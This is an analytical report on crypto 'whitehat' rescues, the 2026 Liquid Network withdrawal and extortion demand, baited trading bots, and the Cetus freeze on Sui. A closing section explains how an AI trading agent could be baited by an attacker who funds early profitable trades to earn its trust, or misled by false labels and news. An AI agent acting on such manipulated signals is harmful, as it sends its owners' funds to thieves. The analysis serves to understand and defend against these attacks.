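The Makina Finance case was less clearly a rescue. A thief sent the public mempool a transaction that would have taken 1,299 ether, worth about $4.13 million. An address that Matos links to a block builder took the ether first, and most of it went to two addresses connected with the builder. Matos points out that the builder could then return the money, negotiate a reward, demand more than usual or keep it all. Makina had no agreement with the builder that set a reward or a deadline.

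Calling all these operators rescuers because they stopped a thief from getting the money gives them credit for an outcome they may not have intended, and the label would apply equally to an operator who kept everything. Calling them thieves from the start, because they took property without the owner's permission, is a fair description of the transaction, but it would also cover the Lien rescuers if Lien's developers hadn't consented.

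It seems most useful to treat the operator as neither a thief nor a rescuer until they have had a reasonable chance to return the money. The software can't tell whose money it is, but the operator can find out within hours. Anyone who knows where the money came from and still keeps it is a second thief. Asking for a reward is harder to classify, especially if the operator won't return anything until the owner agrees to pay it.

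This answer works better for Yoink than for the bots at sBOLD. After the rsETH theft, Yoink's operator could still return 99.4% of the money. At sBOLD, the bots had spent $1.78 million on fees before their operators could have investigated. The operators had allowed that spending earlier, when they decided how much their bots could bid. Returning what was left could not recover the fees, though the operators could offer to repay them with their own money.

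The fees also affect whether the owners are better off when bots take over. At sBOLD, the bots were left with $1.12 million of the roughly $2.9 million that the thief might have taken. Assuming the thief would have taken it all, the depositors gained only if the bot operators returned a share of what they had left that was more than about 2.6 times the share the thief would have returned. For the rsETH, the operators' share needed to be only slightly larger than the thief's.

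The assumption that the thief would have emptied sBOLD alone is plausible. The thief's wallets took $520,000 in about eight minutes while competing with the bots. At that rate, they would have taken around $2.5 million by the time K3 paused the vault, and probably more without the competition. So the bots may not have increased the loss much. If K3 had paused the vault sooner, however, the bots would have added substantially to the loss, because they helped empty the vault in eight minutes.

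Safe Harbor, the legal framework that SEAL promotes, tries to settle some of this in advance. A project that adopts it names the address where rescued money must go and fixes the reward. Rescuers have 72 hours to deliver the money, or six hours under Immunefi's version, so an operator can't stay undecided indefinitely. Matos notes that this works only if builders check which projects have signed up and are willing to put the terms ahead of profit. The project must also have signed up before the theft, and it's less clear how its terms would help someone like the owner of the rsETH, whose tokens were in a private wallet.

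## Who counts as a rescuer: the Liquid Network withdrawal of 2026

The people who emptied the Liquid Network on September 6, 2026 could not claim, as the operator of a bot like Yoink can, that software took the money before anyone knew whose it was. They practised for a day, withdrew about $320 million in bitcoin, and four hours later said they were whitehats. They returned 85% of it the next day and kept the rest. TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) ranks the withdrawal as the largest cryptocurrency theft of the year up to then, ahead of April's theft from Kelp's bridge.

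### How the bitcoin left

Liquid is a sidechain, a separate blockchain that exchanges and traders use to move bitcoin faster and more privately. Like Nomad's bridge, it holds the original coins in reserve and issues a substitute. The bitcoin stays in a shared wallet, and the substitute is called L-BTC. Fifteen companies guard the wallet, and eleven of them must sign each withdrawal. Their computers run Elements, open-source software maintained by Blockstream, the company that built Liquid.

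Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so everyone relies on Elements to check that nobody has created money from nothing. A flaw in that check let the group create about 4,000 unbacked L-BTC. They redeemed it through SideSwap, a service that handles withdrawals for customers, and had the bitcoin about 35 minutes later. The shared wallet fell from 4,205 bitcoin to 203, according to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*. Including the proceeds of a few small trial withdrawals, the group held 3,998.5 bitcoin.

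Narula (2026) argues in *liquid hack* that 10,000 signers would have been little safer than 15, because the signers were all doing their job and the L-BTC appeared real in their software. Some nodes apparently ran an older version without the flaw, and the network split over the false tokens, but the withdrawal still went through. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals, and returned its 4 bitcoin fee. A withdrawal cap of the kind Ahmadvand and colleagues describe would have blocked a single request for more than 90% of the reserve.

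### Three days of messages

The two sides negotiated by writing messages into Bitcoin transactions, where anyone could see them. Bitquery decoded 26 in the first three days, many of them encrypted. The first was "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". Eight hours later the group wrote that it was "sending most back", gave the shared wallet's address and asked if that was OK. Blockstream replied, "Yes, thank you."

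That exchange may have caused some of the later trouble. Blockstream could have meant only to confirm the address, while the group could have taken its message as consent to return "most" of the money. By September 9, neither side had said publicly whether they had agreed on an amount.

The group then said it would return nothing until Blockstream fixed the flaw, and warned that even the newest version of the code was unsafe. On the morning of September 7, Blockstream wrote that it had patched the computers that handle withdrawals. The group sent back 3,400 bitcoin that afternoon, nearly 26 hours after taking it. Blockstream added a second fix on September 8, so the warning about the newest version was probably right.

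Meanwhile, impostors sent the group two messages in Blockstream's name, offering it 98 bitcoin as a reward and asking it to send the rest to a different address. Blockstream signed its real messages with a published key, so the group could recognize the fakes, and after the first one it asked Blockstream to confirm the return address again. Other strangers offered money laundering or free legal help.

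*'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) described the negotiation as over, with the 598.5 bitcoin as the group's reward. But the next day, September 9, the group demanded that Blockstream pay 10% "using your own money as bug bounty". It wrote that Blockstream would otherwise cause L-BTC holders a 15% loss. It accused the company of setting aside only $1.5 million, "maybe even 0", to secure $5 billion in assets, and promised to publish the key to their encrypted messages.

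Blockstream refused on September 11. It said it didn't want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers, according to 品傳媒's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026). It also brought in law enforcement, as CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026) reports.

### What the refusal cost

The group didn't say what the 10% was a percentage of. If it meant the whole withdrawal, it was asking for about 400 bitcoin, presumably in exchange for the 598.5 it still held. Blockstream's refusal left Liquid's reserve about 600 bitcoin short, with only about 86 cents of bitcoin backing each dollar of L-BTC.

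Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026), a status note from September 10, said Liquid was producing blocks again but withdrawals were still suspended while work continued on restoring the reserve. Restoring it took until November 2, when payments of 300 and 250 bitcoin followed an earlier one of 50. The companies that run Liquid didn't name the payer. 品傳媒 reports that Samson Mow, one of Liquid's directors, said the money came from Blockstream, and EconoTimes' *Liquid Reserves Remain Short of LBTC Supply After Blockstream Transfer* (2026) also attributes the 300 bitcoin to the company.

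If Blockstream paid all of it and the group would have kept its side of the deal, refusing cost about 200 bitcoin more than accepting, or $16 million at September's price. By refusing, Blockstream avoided showing the next group that such a demand works. Holders got their full backing again, but they could not withdraw for weeks, and direct withdrawals were still under extra controls in early November.

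The group kept its 598.5 bitcoin. On November 28 it moved them to two new addresses, for the first time since the talks broke down. By then they were worth about $35.5 million, down from $47 million in September, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. CoinLab notes that it's unclear whether the group was preparing to sell.

### Was any of it a rescue?

The group could have kept everything, but it made contact within hours, gave Blockstream details of the flaw and returned $272 million. There was also some danger that someone else would discover the flaw by reading a partial fix, which according to Bitquery had been in the public code since September 2 but not in the version Liquid was running. The share the group kept, about 15%, was not unusual. Nomad offered 10% to people who returned its money, and K3 offered 15%.

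But Nomad and K3 chose to make those offers. The Liquid group set its own price and held other people's money until somebody paid. As far as anyone knows, nobody else was attacking Liquid, and the group could have proved the flaw by withdrawing a tiny amount. Waiting for a patch justified holding the bitcoin for a day, but not for three months. The group also aimed the threat at the L-BTC holders, the people a rescuer would have been protecting.

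The group's complaint about Blockstream's security spending may have been fair, but its figures are doubtful. The shared wallet held about $335 million. If Liquid did carry $5 billion in assets, most of that was in other tokens that the wallet never backed.

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, wrote early on that draining a bridge and then asking for contact "doesn't look like usual white hats practices". He added that criminals don't usually try to contact their victims either. He wondered if the group were well-meaning people who had been experimenting with large language models and didn't know how to report a flaw responsibly. No public evidence identifies the group or shows that it used AI. Inexperience could explain what the group did on the first day, but it doesn't explain the ultimatum on the third day well.

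The return of the 3,400 bitcoin looks something like a rescue, though probably an unnecessary one. Keeping the other 598.5 was extortion by September 9 at the latest, when the group threatened the holders with a loss unless Blockstream paid.

### Magic Eden: holding 23,155 collectibles for their owners

A rescue later that month was much easier to recognize. Customers of Magic Eden, a marketplace for digital collectibles (NFTs), had given permissions to a payment processor that Magic Eden stopped using in late 2024. Magic Eden had since closed the part of the marketplace that the flaw affected, but the permissions still worked, and thieves were using them. The thieves took hundreds of collectibles and 660 ether's worth of tokens, about $1.78 million, according to White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH*.

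A researcher known as 0xQuit led an effort that used the same weakness to take 23,155 collectibles before the thieves could. He valued them at more than $5.7 million, or roughly $250 each, and said he would return them once their owners had cancelled the old permissions.

Like the Liquid group, 0xQuit set a condition for returning the property. But his condition protected the owners, since a thief could have taken a collectible again as soon as it returned to an exposed wallet. The condition was a small burden on the owners, and he gained nothing from it. The theft was also already under way when he stepped in, so unlike Trust at SushiSwap, he didn't have to guess whether a thief would come.

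### AnySwap: how a thief became a whitehat

The bridge AnySwap, also called Multichain, had a similar problem with permissions in January 2022. The company warned its users, but many didn't cancel their permissions in time, and thieves kept taking tokens as they arrived in exposed wallets. BlockSec's *The Race Against Time and Strategy* (2022) describes the firm's attempt to take the tokens before the thieves could.

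BlockSec wrote a statement of its plan and published its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. This let BlockSec prove later that it had declared its intentions in advance, without telling thieves anything useful. The rescued money went to a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The Liquid group, by contrast, called itself a whitehat only when it already had the bitcoin.

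The rescue itself went badly. BlockSec tried to protect 161 users who hadn't protected themselves, and succeeded with 14. Across all the participants it identified, the totals were:

| | Rescuers | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 9 | 21 |
| Ether taken | 483 | 1,433 |
| Paid to miners | 296 (61%) | 149 (10%) |
| Left after fees | 187 | 1,284 |

The rescuers paid about six times the attackers' rate, partly because they were bidding against one another. At one point, two of them offered miners 80% and 81% of the money they were trying to save. Nearly all the rescuers' fees came from one account, and some of the largest attackers avoided the auction and paid miners nothing, so the gap doesn't mean rescuers always pay more.

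The division between the columns is also uncertain. Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, first labelled one account an exploiter and later a whitehat. Between the two labels, the account's owner negotiated with someone about 347 of the 433 ether it had taken. That person thanked the owner for "getting" the money and offered a tip of 50 ether. The owner promised to return 258 and said that the remaining 39, after the tip, had gone to miners to outbid attackers. BlockSec attributes the offer to AnySwap, though it reads more like a message from a customer whose ether never arrived.

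BlockSec objects that this "whitewashed" a thief and was unfair to real whitehats. That may be right, but an honest rescuer would also have explained the 39 ether as the owner did. The tip was about 14% of the money under discussion, almost the same share that the Liquid group kept, but here the other side had proposed the sum and the owner returned the rest.

### Whose goodwill saved the money

SEAL's list of rescues shows how often the owners depended on people they couldn't identify. The $77.7 million on it in April 2026 divides up as follows:

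| Credited to | Entries | Value | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Multiple Whitehats" at Nomad | 1 | $33.0 million | 42% |
| Anonymous whitehats, November 2025 | 4 | $15.7 million | 20% |
| BlockSec | 5 | $13.7 million | 18% |
| c0ffeebabe | 10 | $12.6 million | 16% |
| BitFinding and Fuzzland | 4 | $2.6 million | 3% |

BlockSec, BitFinding and Fuzzland are companies, with customers and reputations to lose. Together they returned about a fifth of the money. The rest came from people whom SEAL lists under a pseudonym or no name. As at Nomad, some of them may have returned it for fear of being caught.

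c0ffeebabe made ten of the 24 rescues but saved only a sixth of the money. Leaving out Nomad, where it's unclear how much was really a rescue, c0ffeebabe's share rises to 28%. More than half of c0ffeebabe's total is the $7 million listed for Curve, which Fortune valued at $5.4 million. A pseudonym can build a reputation too, and c0ffeebabe has used this one since at least April 2023. But the operator could have kept any of these sums, and the owners would have had little chance of finding out whom to sue.

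The list leaves out the roughly $10 million that a bot operator returned to Ronin in 2024, BACKRUNNER's $11.2 million, and the $750,000 that HYDN saved at SushiSwap. Adding these, and the Magic Eden collectibles if 0xQuit keeps his promise, brings the total to about $105 million and reduces c0ffeebabe's share to 12%. Yoink's $7.7 million belongs on the list only if the operator returns it.

The Liquid withdrawal is the hardest case to classify and by far the largest. If SEAL added the bitcoin that the Liquid group returned to its list of rescues, that entry would be worth three and a half times the other 24 combined. Because the list covers only successful rescues, it doesn't show how often someone took money from a thief and kept it.

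### What Safe Harbor would change

SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement relies less on this goodwill because it sets an address, a reward and a 72-hour deadline in advance. SEAL says the agreement supports researchers who save money from projects "under active exploit", so it seems to offer little to someone who finds a flaw before a thief does, as samczsun did at Lien.

Even if Liquid had adopted such terms, the group would have had a weak claim to them, because the only known theft in progress was the one it was carrying out. It returned the 3,400 bitcoin well within 72 hours, but it still had the other 598.5 after 83 days. Adopting the terms would have meant publishing an address and a reward in advance, so nobody could have read "Yes, thank you" as agreement to a discount.

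Applying the terms to Magic Eden would have been awkward for a different reason. The flaw was in an old payment processor for a closed marketplace, so someone would have had to adopt the terms for code that was no longer in use. A rescuer waiting for thousands of owners to cancel their permissions would also struggle to meet a 72-hour deadline, unless the rescuer could hand everything to the project in the meantime.

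A fixed reward might have prevented the haggling at AnySwap, but not the fees. BlockSec suggested that miners give certified whitehats priority, projects pay the bidding costs, and rescuers coordinate instead of competing. Priority would have saved the most money, but someone would have had to decide which whitehats to certify.

A rescuer who follows the agreement still takes a legal risk. A project can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors, or depositors who haven't consented to it. Nomad could only offer to argue against charges. Narula points out that Liquid users might have claims even if they got all their bitcoin back, because they couldn't trade while the network was halted. She meant claims against the companies involved, but a rescuer whose withdrawal forces a shutdown could face the same complaint. A rescuer might also have to give up anonymity to rely on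 the agreement in court.

The main worry about such agreements is that a thief who fears arrest can return the money, collect a reward and call the whole thing a rescue. Returning the money is more profitable than keeping it only if the reward exceeds what the thief expects to end up with after allowing for laundering costs and the chance of losing it all. With a 10% reward, this is true only for a thief who expects to keep less than a tenth of the money. Fear of prison would make returning it attractive to more thieves, but only if they believed the agreement would protect them from prosecution.

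A cap makes the reward a smaller share of the theft as the theft gets larger. If Liquid had capped its reward at $1 million, the group would have been entitled to about 0.3% of what it took. Few people would plan a $320 million theft for that, so a capped reward gives large thieves little reason to pose as rescuers. It also gives them almost no reason to return the money, so projects that have already lost a great deal tend to offer more.

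The agreement is more vulnerable to a thief who stages the emergency, stealing a little through one address and "rescuing" the rest through another to collect the reward. A project can exclude anyone connected to the original theft, but it may be unable to detect the connection when both addresses are anonymous. Even then, the reward is capped, and the owners get back everything else that went through the second address, minus fees. The Liquid group had not agreed to such a limit and kept $47 million.

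## Automated systems that were baited or misled

The bots that took over Trust's rescue could do so without identifying its purpose. Anyone who can make a bad trade look like a good one can exploit bots that work this way. In June 2026, an attacker did this to take about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known trading bot on Ethereum. In 2023, other trading bots lost about $25 million to a trap. In October 2026, a bot with a more helpful purpose delivered about $392,000 to a thief, although nobody had set a trap for it.

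### How a sandwich attack works

jaredfromsubway.eth makes its money from sandwich attacks, buying just before someone else's purchase pushes the price up and selling just after.

Suppose an exchange pool holds 100 ether and 100,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two balances stays constant. Ignoring fees, a user who spends 10 ether gets 9,091 tokens. If a bot spends 5 ether first, it gets 4,762 tokens, and the user's 10 ether then buys only 8,282. The bot sells its tokens back for 5.97 ether, a profit of 0.97. Users can set a limit on how much worse the price may get before a trade fails, so this attack works only if the user's limit allows about 9% fewer tokens than expected.

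*Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) cites an estimate that the bot carried out roughly 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks from November 2024 to October 2025. Its anonymous operator named it after a disgraced former spokesman for the Subway sandwich chain.

The bot often risks a lot of money for a small gain. In May 2026, it committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade worth a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). This is safe only if the bot can always sell what it has just bought.

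### Bait that paid out

Over several weeks, the attacker created 66 counterfeits of well-known tokens and fake exchange pools where trading them looked profitable. To make those trades, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real tokens, much as SushiSwap's users had given permissions to a contract they trusted.

The early trades used up the permissions and paid the bot small, real profits. The security firm Blockaid's analysis, *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, describes one of about $2. Later trades left the permissions open, and on June 20 the attacker used them all in a single transaction. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the baiting lasted 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes. The bot had authorized every transfer in advance, and nobody had stolen its key or broken into its software.

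### $7.5 million or $15 million

Some reports put the loss at twice that amount. Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, reported more than $15 million and linked to a post on X by an account using the bot's name. The Block found that this account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promotional posts, and concluded that it was probably an impersonator. The account was offering a $1 million reward for returning the money and asking people with information to contact it privately. Protos calls its offers scams and reports that the news site Cointelegraph shared one with its 2.9 million followers before deleting it. Torpey points out that Blockaid's own alert had tagged the account, which probably added to the confusion.

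The ledger supports the lower figure, and no security firm has traced a larger loss. The attacker took about 1,475 ether in token form and $4.9 million in two tokens designed to be worth a dollar each. The total was $7.5 million with ether at about $1,740, the price implied by The Block's figures. The same tokens would have been worth $15 million only if ether had cost about $6,800.

The real operator seems to have sent the attacker a message on the ledger from jaredfromsubway.eth's address. The sender began with "Well played" and threatened legal action unless the attacker returned 2,150 ether within 48 hours. The attacker would have kept about half of what they had, a far larger reward than the 10% at Nomad or the 15% at K3. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money.

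People who said the bot had sandwiched them also wrote to the attacker to ask for refunds. One called the attacker "our Robin Hood in a White Hat". But the attacker had sent 1,000 ether through the privacy service Tornado Cash, which suggests they weren't planning to return it.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, sandwich bots lost much more because they couldn't finish their trades. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno placed eight trades as bait, and the bots planned to buy before each one and sell after it.

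The brothers were running validators, which normally can't see inside a block until they have signed it. They used a fault in a relay's software to see a block's contents before it was final, then inserted their own transactions. The bots made their opening purchases but not the sales that were supposed to follow. In the example above, the bot would have spent 5 ether and been left holding 4,762 tokens. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), prosecutors showed at trial that one bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. Prosecutors said the operation took about $25 million in 12 seconds.

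The brothers were indicted in May 2024 for wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. No federal prosecutor had brought a case like it before. Prosecutors said the brothers had spent months planning a high-speed bait-and-switch, while the defence said it was a legitimate trading strategy. The jury failed to agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* cites a note from the jurors saying that some of them had cried and many had not slept.

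The brothers then asked the judge to acquit them. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry advocacy group, filed a brief supporting them. It argued that the government could cite no written rule or express promise, and so relied on the idea that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave like a "legitimate" one. Prosecutors had compared the case to spoofing, in which a trader places orders while secretly intending to cancel them. The group replied that traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against spoofing, whereas Ethereum's validators agree to no terms. It said that punishing the brothers under unwritten rules would deny them fair notice.

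That is a strong argument about what validators owe to others, but it doesn't settle the whole case, because the brothers' validator had also sent the relay false data. Judge Jessica Clarke addressed that point on November 16, 2026, when she acquitted both brothers of all charges. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. The relay software's failure to check the data had made the exploit possible, but it also led Clarke to find that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

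Chowdhary reports that the case is closed and there will be no retrial. But the ruling doesn't make baiting bots legal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke said she was deciding only whether the evidence could support these charges, not whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

A case over jaredfromsubway.eth might turn out differently. Clarke found that the brothers' trades contained no false statements, but the tokens in the 2026 trap carried the names of real tokens, and the bot acted on them. A prosecutor could argue that the names were false statements that deceived the bot. The defence could still reply, as the brothers' supporters did, that Ethereum has no rules against such conduct. The bot's operator would also have to come forward and explain to a jury how the bot made money.

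### A delivery to the Cetus thief

The bot lostandfound.eth looks for bridge withdrawals that people started but never finished, completes them, and asks the owners for a tip of 5% to 10%. On October 16, 2026, it completed eight withdrawals for the thief who had stolen about $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025. Onchain Diary's *Sui Bridge Claim Bot Paid the Cetus Hacker $392K* reports that the thief received 86 ether, 0.9 bitcoin in token form and 109,000 USDT, a dollar token issued by Tether. The operator estimates the total at $392,000.

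The thief had sent the money from Sui, the blockchain that Cetus runs on, towards Ethereum on the day of the theft. Validators on Sui froze about $162 million of the loot, as The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reported, but the money sent towards Ethereum had already left and was waiting to be withdrawn there. Anyone could complete the withdrawals, but the bridge would pay only the address that the thief had named, so the bot could only pay the thief or leave the withdrawals alone.

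The bot didn't check the sender's or the payee's address, although both were in the data and public reports had linked the payee to the theft for 17 months. It was processing a batch that included forgotten withdrawals by ordinary users, and its software didn't distinguish the thief's withdrawal from theirs. It also requested a tip from the thief, which at its usual rates would have been between $20,000 and $39,000.

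The operator appears to have accepted the blame. According to Onchain Diary, the reply was "You're Right, Our Mistake". By October 20, Tether had blocked the receiving address, which froze the 109,000 USDT, or about 28% of the total. The ether and the bitcoin tokens were not frozen.

The damage the bot did is harder to judge here than in the other cases. The thief could have completed the withdrawals on any day since May 2025, and may have been waiting or may have forgotten them. But while the money was still at the bridge, somebody might have found a way to keep it there.

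### Acting without looking

All of these programs did what their owners had built them to do. Each acted as soon as its fixed trigger occurred, without checking who would gain.

| | 2023 sandwich bots | jaredfromsubway.eth | lostandfound.eth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A purchase to sandwich | A trade that looked profitable | An unfinished withdrawal |
| Warning signs | The size of the stake | Unknown tokens with familiar names, permissions left open | Addresses already linked to a theft |
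| Time to notice | Seconds | About 19 minutes of baiting | 17 months |
| Amount | $25 million | $7.5 million | $392,000 |

The description fits lostandfound.eth best. Nobody could have redirected the withdrawals while it checked the addresses, so a delay would have risked only its operator's tip, if a similar bot had completed them first. A sandwich bot can't delay like this, because the trade it targets will usually be in a block within seconds.

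The description fits the 2023 bots less well. Knowing who had placed the bait might have helped them avoid it, but the bait trades were real, and the bots' strategy would have worked if the relay had kept the block secret. Their owners' mistake was to stake millions of dollars on that secrecy. A limit on each trade would have reduced the loss even if nobody had foreseen the trick.

Limits would also have helped jaredfromsubway.eth. Sixteen open permissions of about 92 ether each accounted for all the ether it lost. A cap of 10 ether per permission would have cut the loss to 160 ether, but the attacker had 66 contracts and could have used them all to collect up to 660. A cap on the total across all permissions would have been safer, and cancelling each unused permission right after the trade would have left almost nothing to take.

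Blockaid recommends a list of approved tokens and trading partners, and sells a service that checks transactions before a bot signs them. It says the service would have stopped the bot from giving the first dangerous permission, because Blockaid had already marked the attacker's contracts as malicious. That depends on when it marked them. Blockaid says it did so before the final theft, but also as the attack was unfolding, when the bot may already have given many of the permissions. A list of approved tokens wouldn't have depended on when the contracts were marked, though a bot using one would presumably have to pass up some profitable trades.

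### Would a more capable agent have done better?

An agent able to investigate would probably have refused to pay the Cetus thief, since a search for the address would have linked it to the theft. But a simple program could also have caught this by comparing the address with a list of known thieves. The instructions for lostandfound.eth did not include such a check, and a more capable agent with the same instructions might have completed the withdrawals just as quickly.

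With jaredfromsubway.eth, a capable agent could have read the counterfeit tokens' code and noticed that all 66 contracts were identical. It might also have drawn the wrong lesson from its profits. Suppose an agent judges new trading partners by experience. If it expects a dishonest partner to cheat on any given trade with probability h, then after n good trades it should multiply the odds that the partner is dishonest by

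(1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a counterparty is dishonest, and assumes a dishonest one would cheat on any given trade with a 10% chance. jaredfromsubway.eth gave its permissions in 42 transactions. After 42 good trades, the agent would put the chance of dishonesty at only 1.2%. But the attacker had planned for the early trades to succeed, so the true chance of cheating on them was zero and their success was no evidence of honesty. An agent that learns from experience can be easier to bait than a program that never trusts anyone, unless it also considers that someone might be paying to gain its trust.

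Intelligence also doesn't help much when the information is false. In February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a transfer. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how the thieves altered the web page where these people approved transactions, deceiving them into authorizing the theft. Unlike the bots, the approvers could stop and think before signing, but they relied on what the altered page showed them. To catch the deception, at least one of them would have needed to check the transaction another way.

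An agent that reads more can be deceived in more ways. The programs in these cases responded to prices, balances and unfinished withdrawals, so nobody could have misled them with words. An agent that had researched the June theft that weekend might have found the $15 million figure in the news and a reward offer from someone using the bot's name, both of which fooled journalists. An agent that looks up a payee before completing a withdrawal could refuse an honest user because somebody had falsely labelled the address as a thief's. Even honest labels can change, as Etherscan's did in the AnySwap case.

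A more capable agent would probably have avoided the Sui payout and might have seen through the counterfeit tokens, but it would have had little chance of discovering the relay's fault from the bait trades. For fast trading, the investigation would have to happen beforehand. A slower agent could study tokens and contracts and list the ones the bot may deal with, and the bot would follow that list and a fixed limit on its losses. An attacker could still try to trick the slower agent into approving a bad token, but the limit would hold as long as that agent could not raise it.

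## What can be stopped afterwards: the Cetus freeze and the Tornado Cash warning

lostandfound.eth could deliver $392,000 to the Cetus thief only because that money had left the Sui blockchain before anyone stopped it. Most of the loot never left. Within hours of the theft in May 2025, the validators who run Sui froze about $162 million, and a week later they voted to take it back without the thief's signature. So a completed transfer can sometimes be undone, if enough of the people who run the network agree. But people who can take money from a thief can also take it from anyone else.

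Nobody can freeze the funds in Tornado Cash, a privacy service on Ethereum. When researchers warned in December 2026 that its cryptography was unsafe, they could only ask users to withdraw their money, about $491 million in total.

### Two hours and twenty minutes

Cetus was the largest exchange on Sui. On May 22, 2025, an arithmetic error in its code let a thief withdraw far more than they had put in. ITC.ua puts the first abnormal transactions at 10:30 a.m. UTC. Monitoring software detected them about ten minutes later, and at 10:57 Cetus shut its main trading pools.

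Cetus ended the withdrawals after 27 minutes by shutting its pools, but the thief still had the money and was sending it across a bridge to Ethereum. Sui's validators began refusing the thief's transactions at 12:50. About $61 million of the $223 million crossed the bridge, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. If it crossed at a steady rate, about $49 million of that left after Cetus had shut its pools, while the validators were still organizing.

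ITC.ua says the freeze covered $174 million. Cetus said $162 million, in a statement quoted in Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash*, and that figure fits better with the $61 million that was not frozen.

A transaction on Sui takes effect only if validators holding more than two thirds of the staked tokens sign it. Validators with just over a third can therefore block an account by refusing to sign. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reported that they didn't need a vote or new software for this. Sui's software already contained a "deny list", which blocks any transaction involving the addresses on it. A commentator quoted by wublock, in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, thought that without the list Cetus would have been too late, even though Sui had only 113 validators to contact.

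That evening, Cetus offered the thief $6 million to return the money. This was less than 3% of the total, well below the 10% that Nomad had offered, but about a tenth of what the thief could still spend. The thief evidently didn't accept, and Cetus asked for a vote on taking the frozen money back.

### Moving the money without the thief's signature

Freezing an account only stops its owner from using it. To move the money, Sui had to make an exception to the rule that only the holder of an account's key can spend from it. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, had proposed code that would let a recovery transaction skip the signature check. Blockworks reports that Mysten Labs withdrew the proposal within hours, after a backlash.

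The upgrade that went to a vote on May 27 did much the same thing. According to the Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, it allowed a chosen address to act as each of the thief's two accounts, but only for one transaction specified in advance. The main change from the first proposal was that the validators would now decide on it openly.

Votes counted in proportion to stake, and the Foundation excluded its own stake. The upgrade would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes votes outweighed the no votes, so just over a quarter of the stake could have approved it, less than it took to freeze the money. The validators would still have had to install the upgrade. People who had lent their tokens to a validator could move them to another if they disagreed with its vote.

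Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days. Coinlive reports that 1.5% abstained and 7.2% didn't take part, which leaves about 0.4% against.

The vote is weaker support for the freeze than it seems, because the validators never voted on whether to freeze the accounts. They had frozen them separately and would presumably have kept them frozen if the upgrade had been rejected. So the choice was between giving the money to its owners and leaving it where nobody could use it.

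The recovered money went into a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec, and any four could authorize a payment. Cetus was supposed to propose payments and OtterSec to check them against the published plan, while the Foundation would sign only if another signer couldn't. But the wallet didn't enforce these roles. Any two of the organizations had enough keys to move the money, so Cetus and the Foundation could have done it without OtterSec's approval. The Foundation also had a financial interest in the recovery, because it was lending Cetus money to help cover the $61 million the attacker got away with. Onchain Diary reports that the victims eventually got back nearly everything.

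### An "emergency brake" that a third can pull

Supporters described the freeze as an "emergency brake". Nefarii.sui, who runs an education project for Sui developers, told critics that validators use it only in extreme cases and with broad agreement among themselves. In *Decentralised networks are not anarchy networks*, Tavus argues that validators are responsible for a network's integrity and shouldn't just watch a theft happen.

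Tavus has a point, since the owners would have lost another $162 million if the validators had done nothing. But the claim about broad agreement is too strong, because validators with a third of the stake can freeze an account even if all the others object. The deny list also has no definition of an extreme case, so users have to rely on the validators' restraint.

Critics also asked who was in charge. A Foundation representative told Blockworks that neither the Foundation nor Mysten Labs could block addresses or control validators. In its response to the theft, Chainflow says the Foundation, Cetus and OtterSec coordinated the freeze. Both accounts can be true, because the Foundation could ask validators to act without being able to order them to. But a request that enough validators follow within about two hours has almost the same effect as an order.

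Crypto Valley Journal points out that a government could make the same request. Aryan Sheikhalian, head of research at the investment firm CMT Digital, told Jakobson in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the vote didn't threaten decentralization because the validators had reached a consensus among themselves. He said it would have been "a different story" if they had been responding to a government. That distinction depends on the validators' motives, which outsiders can't easily check, and the deny list works the same way in both cases.

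Sheikhalian was more worried about the next case. He called the approach "freeze first, govern later" and said it pressures validators to act as "arbiters of last resort". Hasu had made a similar argument against compensating 0xSifu from Lido's treasury.

Cetus was an easy case because almost nobody disputed that the money was stolen. The trap that the Peraire-Bueno brothers set for sandwich bots in 2023 would have been a much harder case. The bots' owners would surely have asked for a freeze, and validators would have had only hours to judge conduct that later divided a jury. Some validators might also have earned money from the bots' trading.

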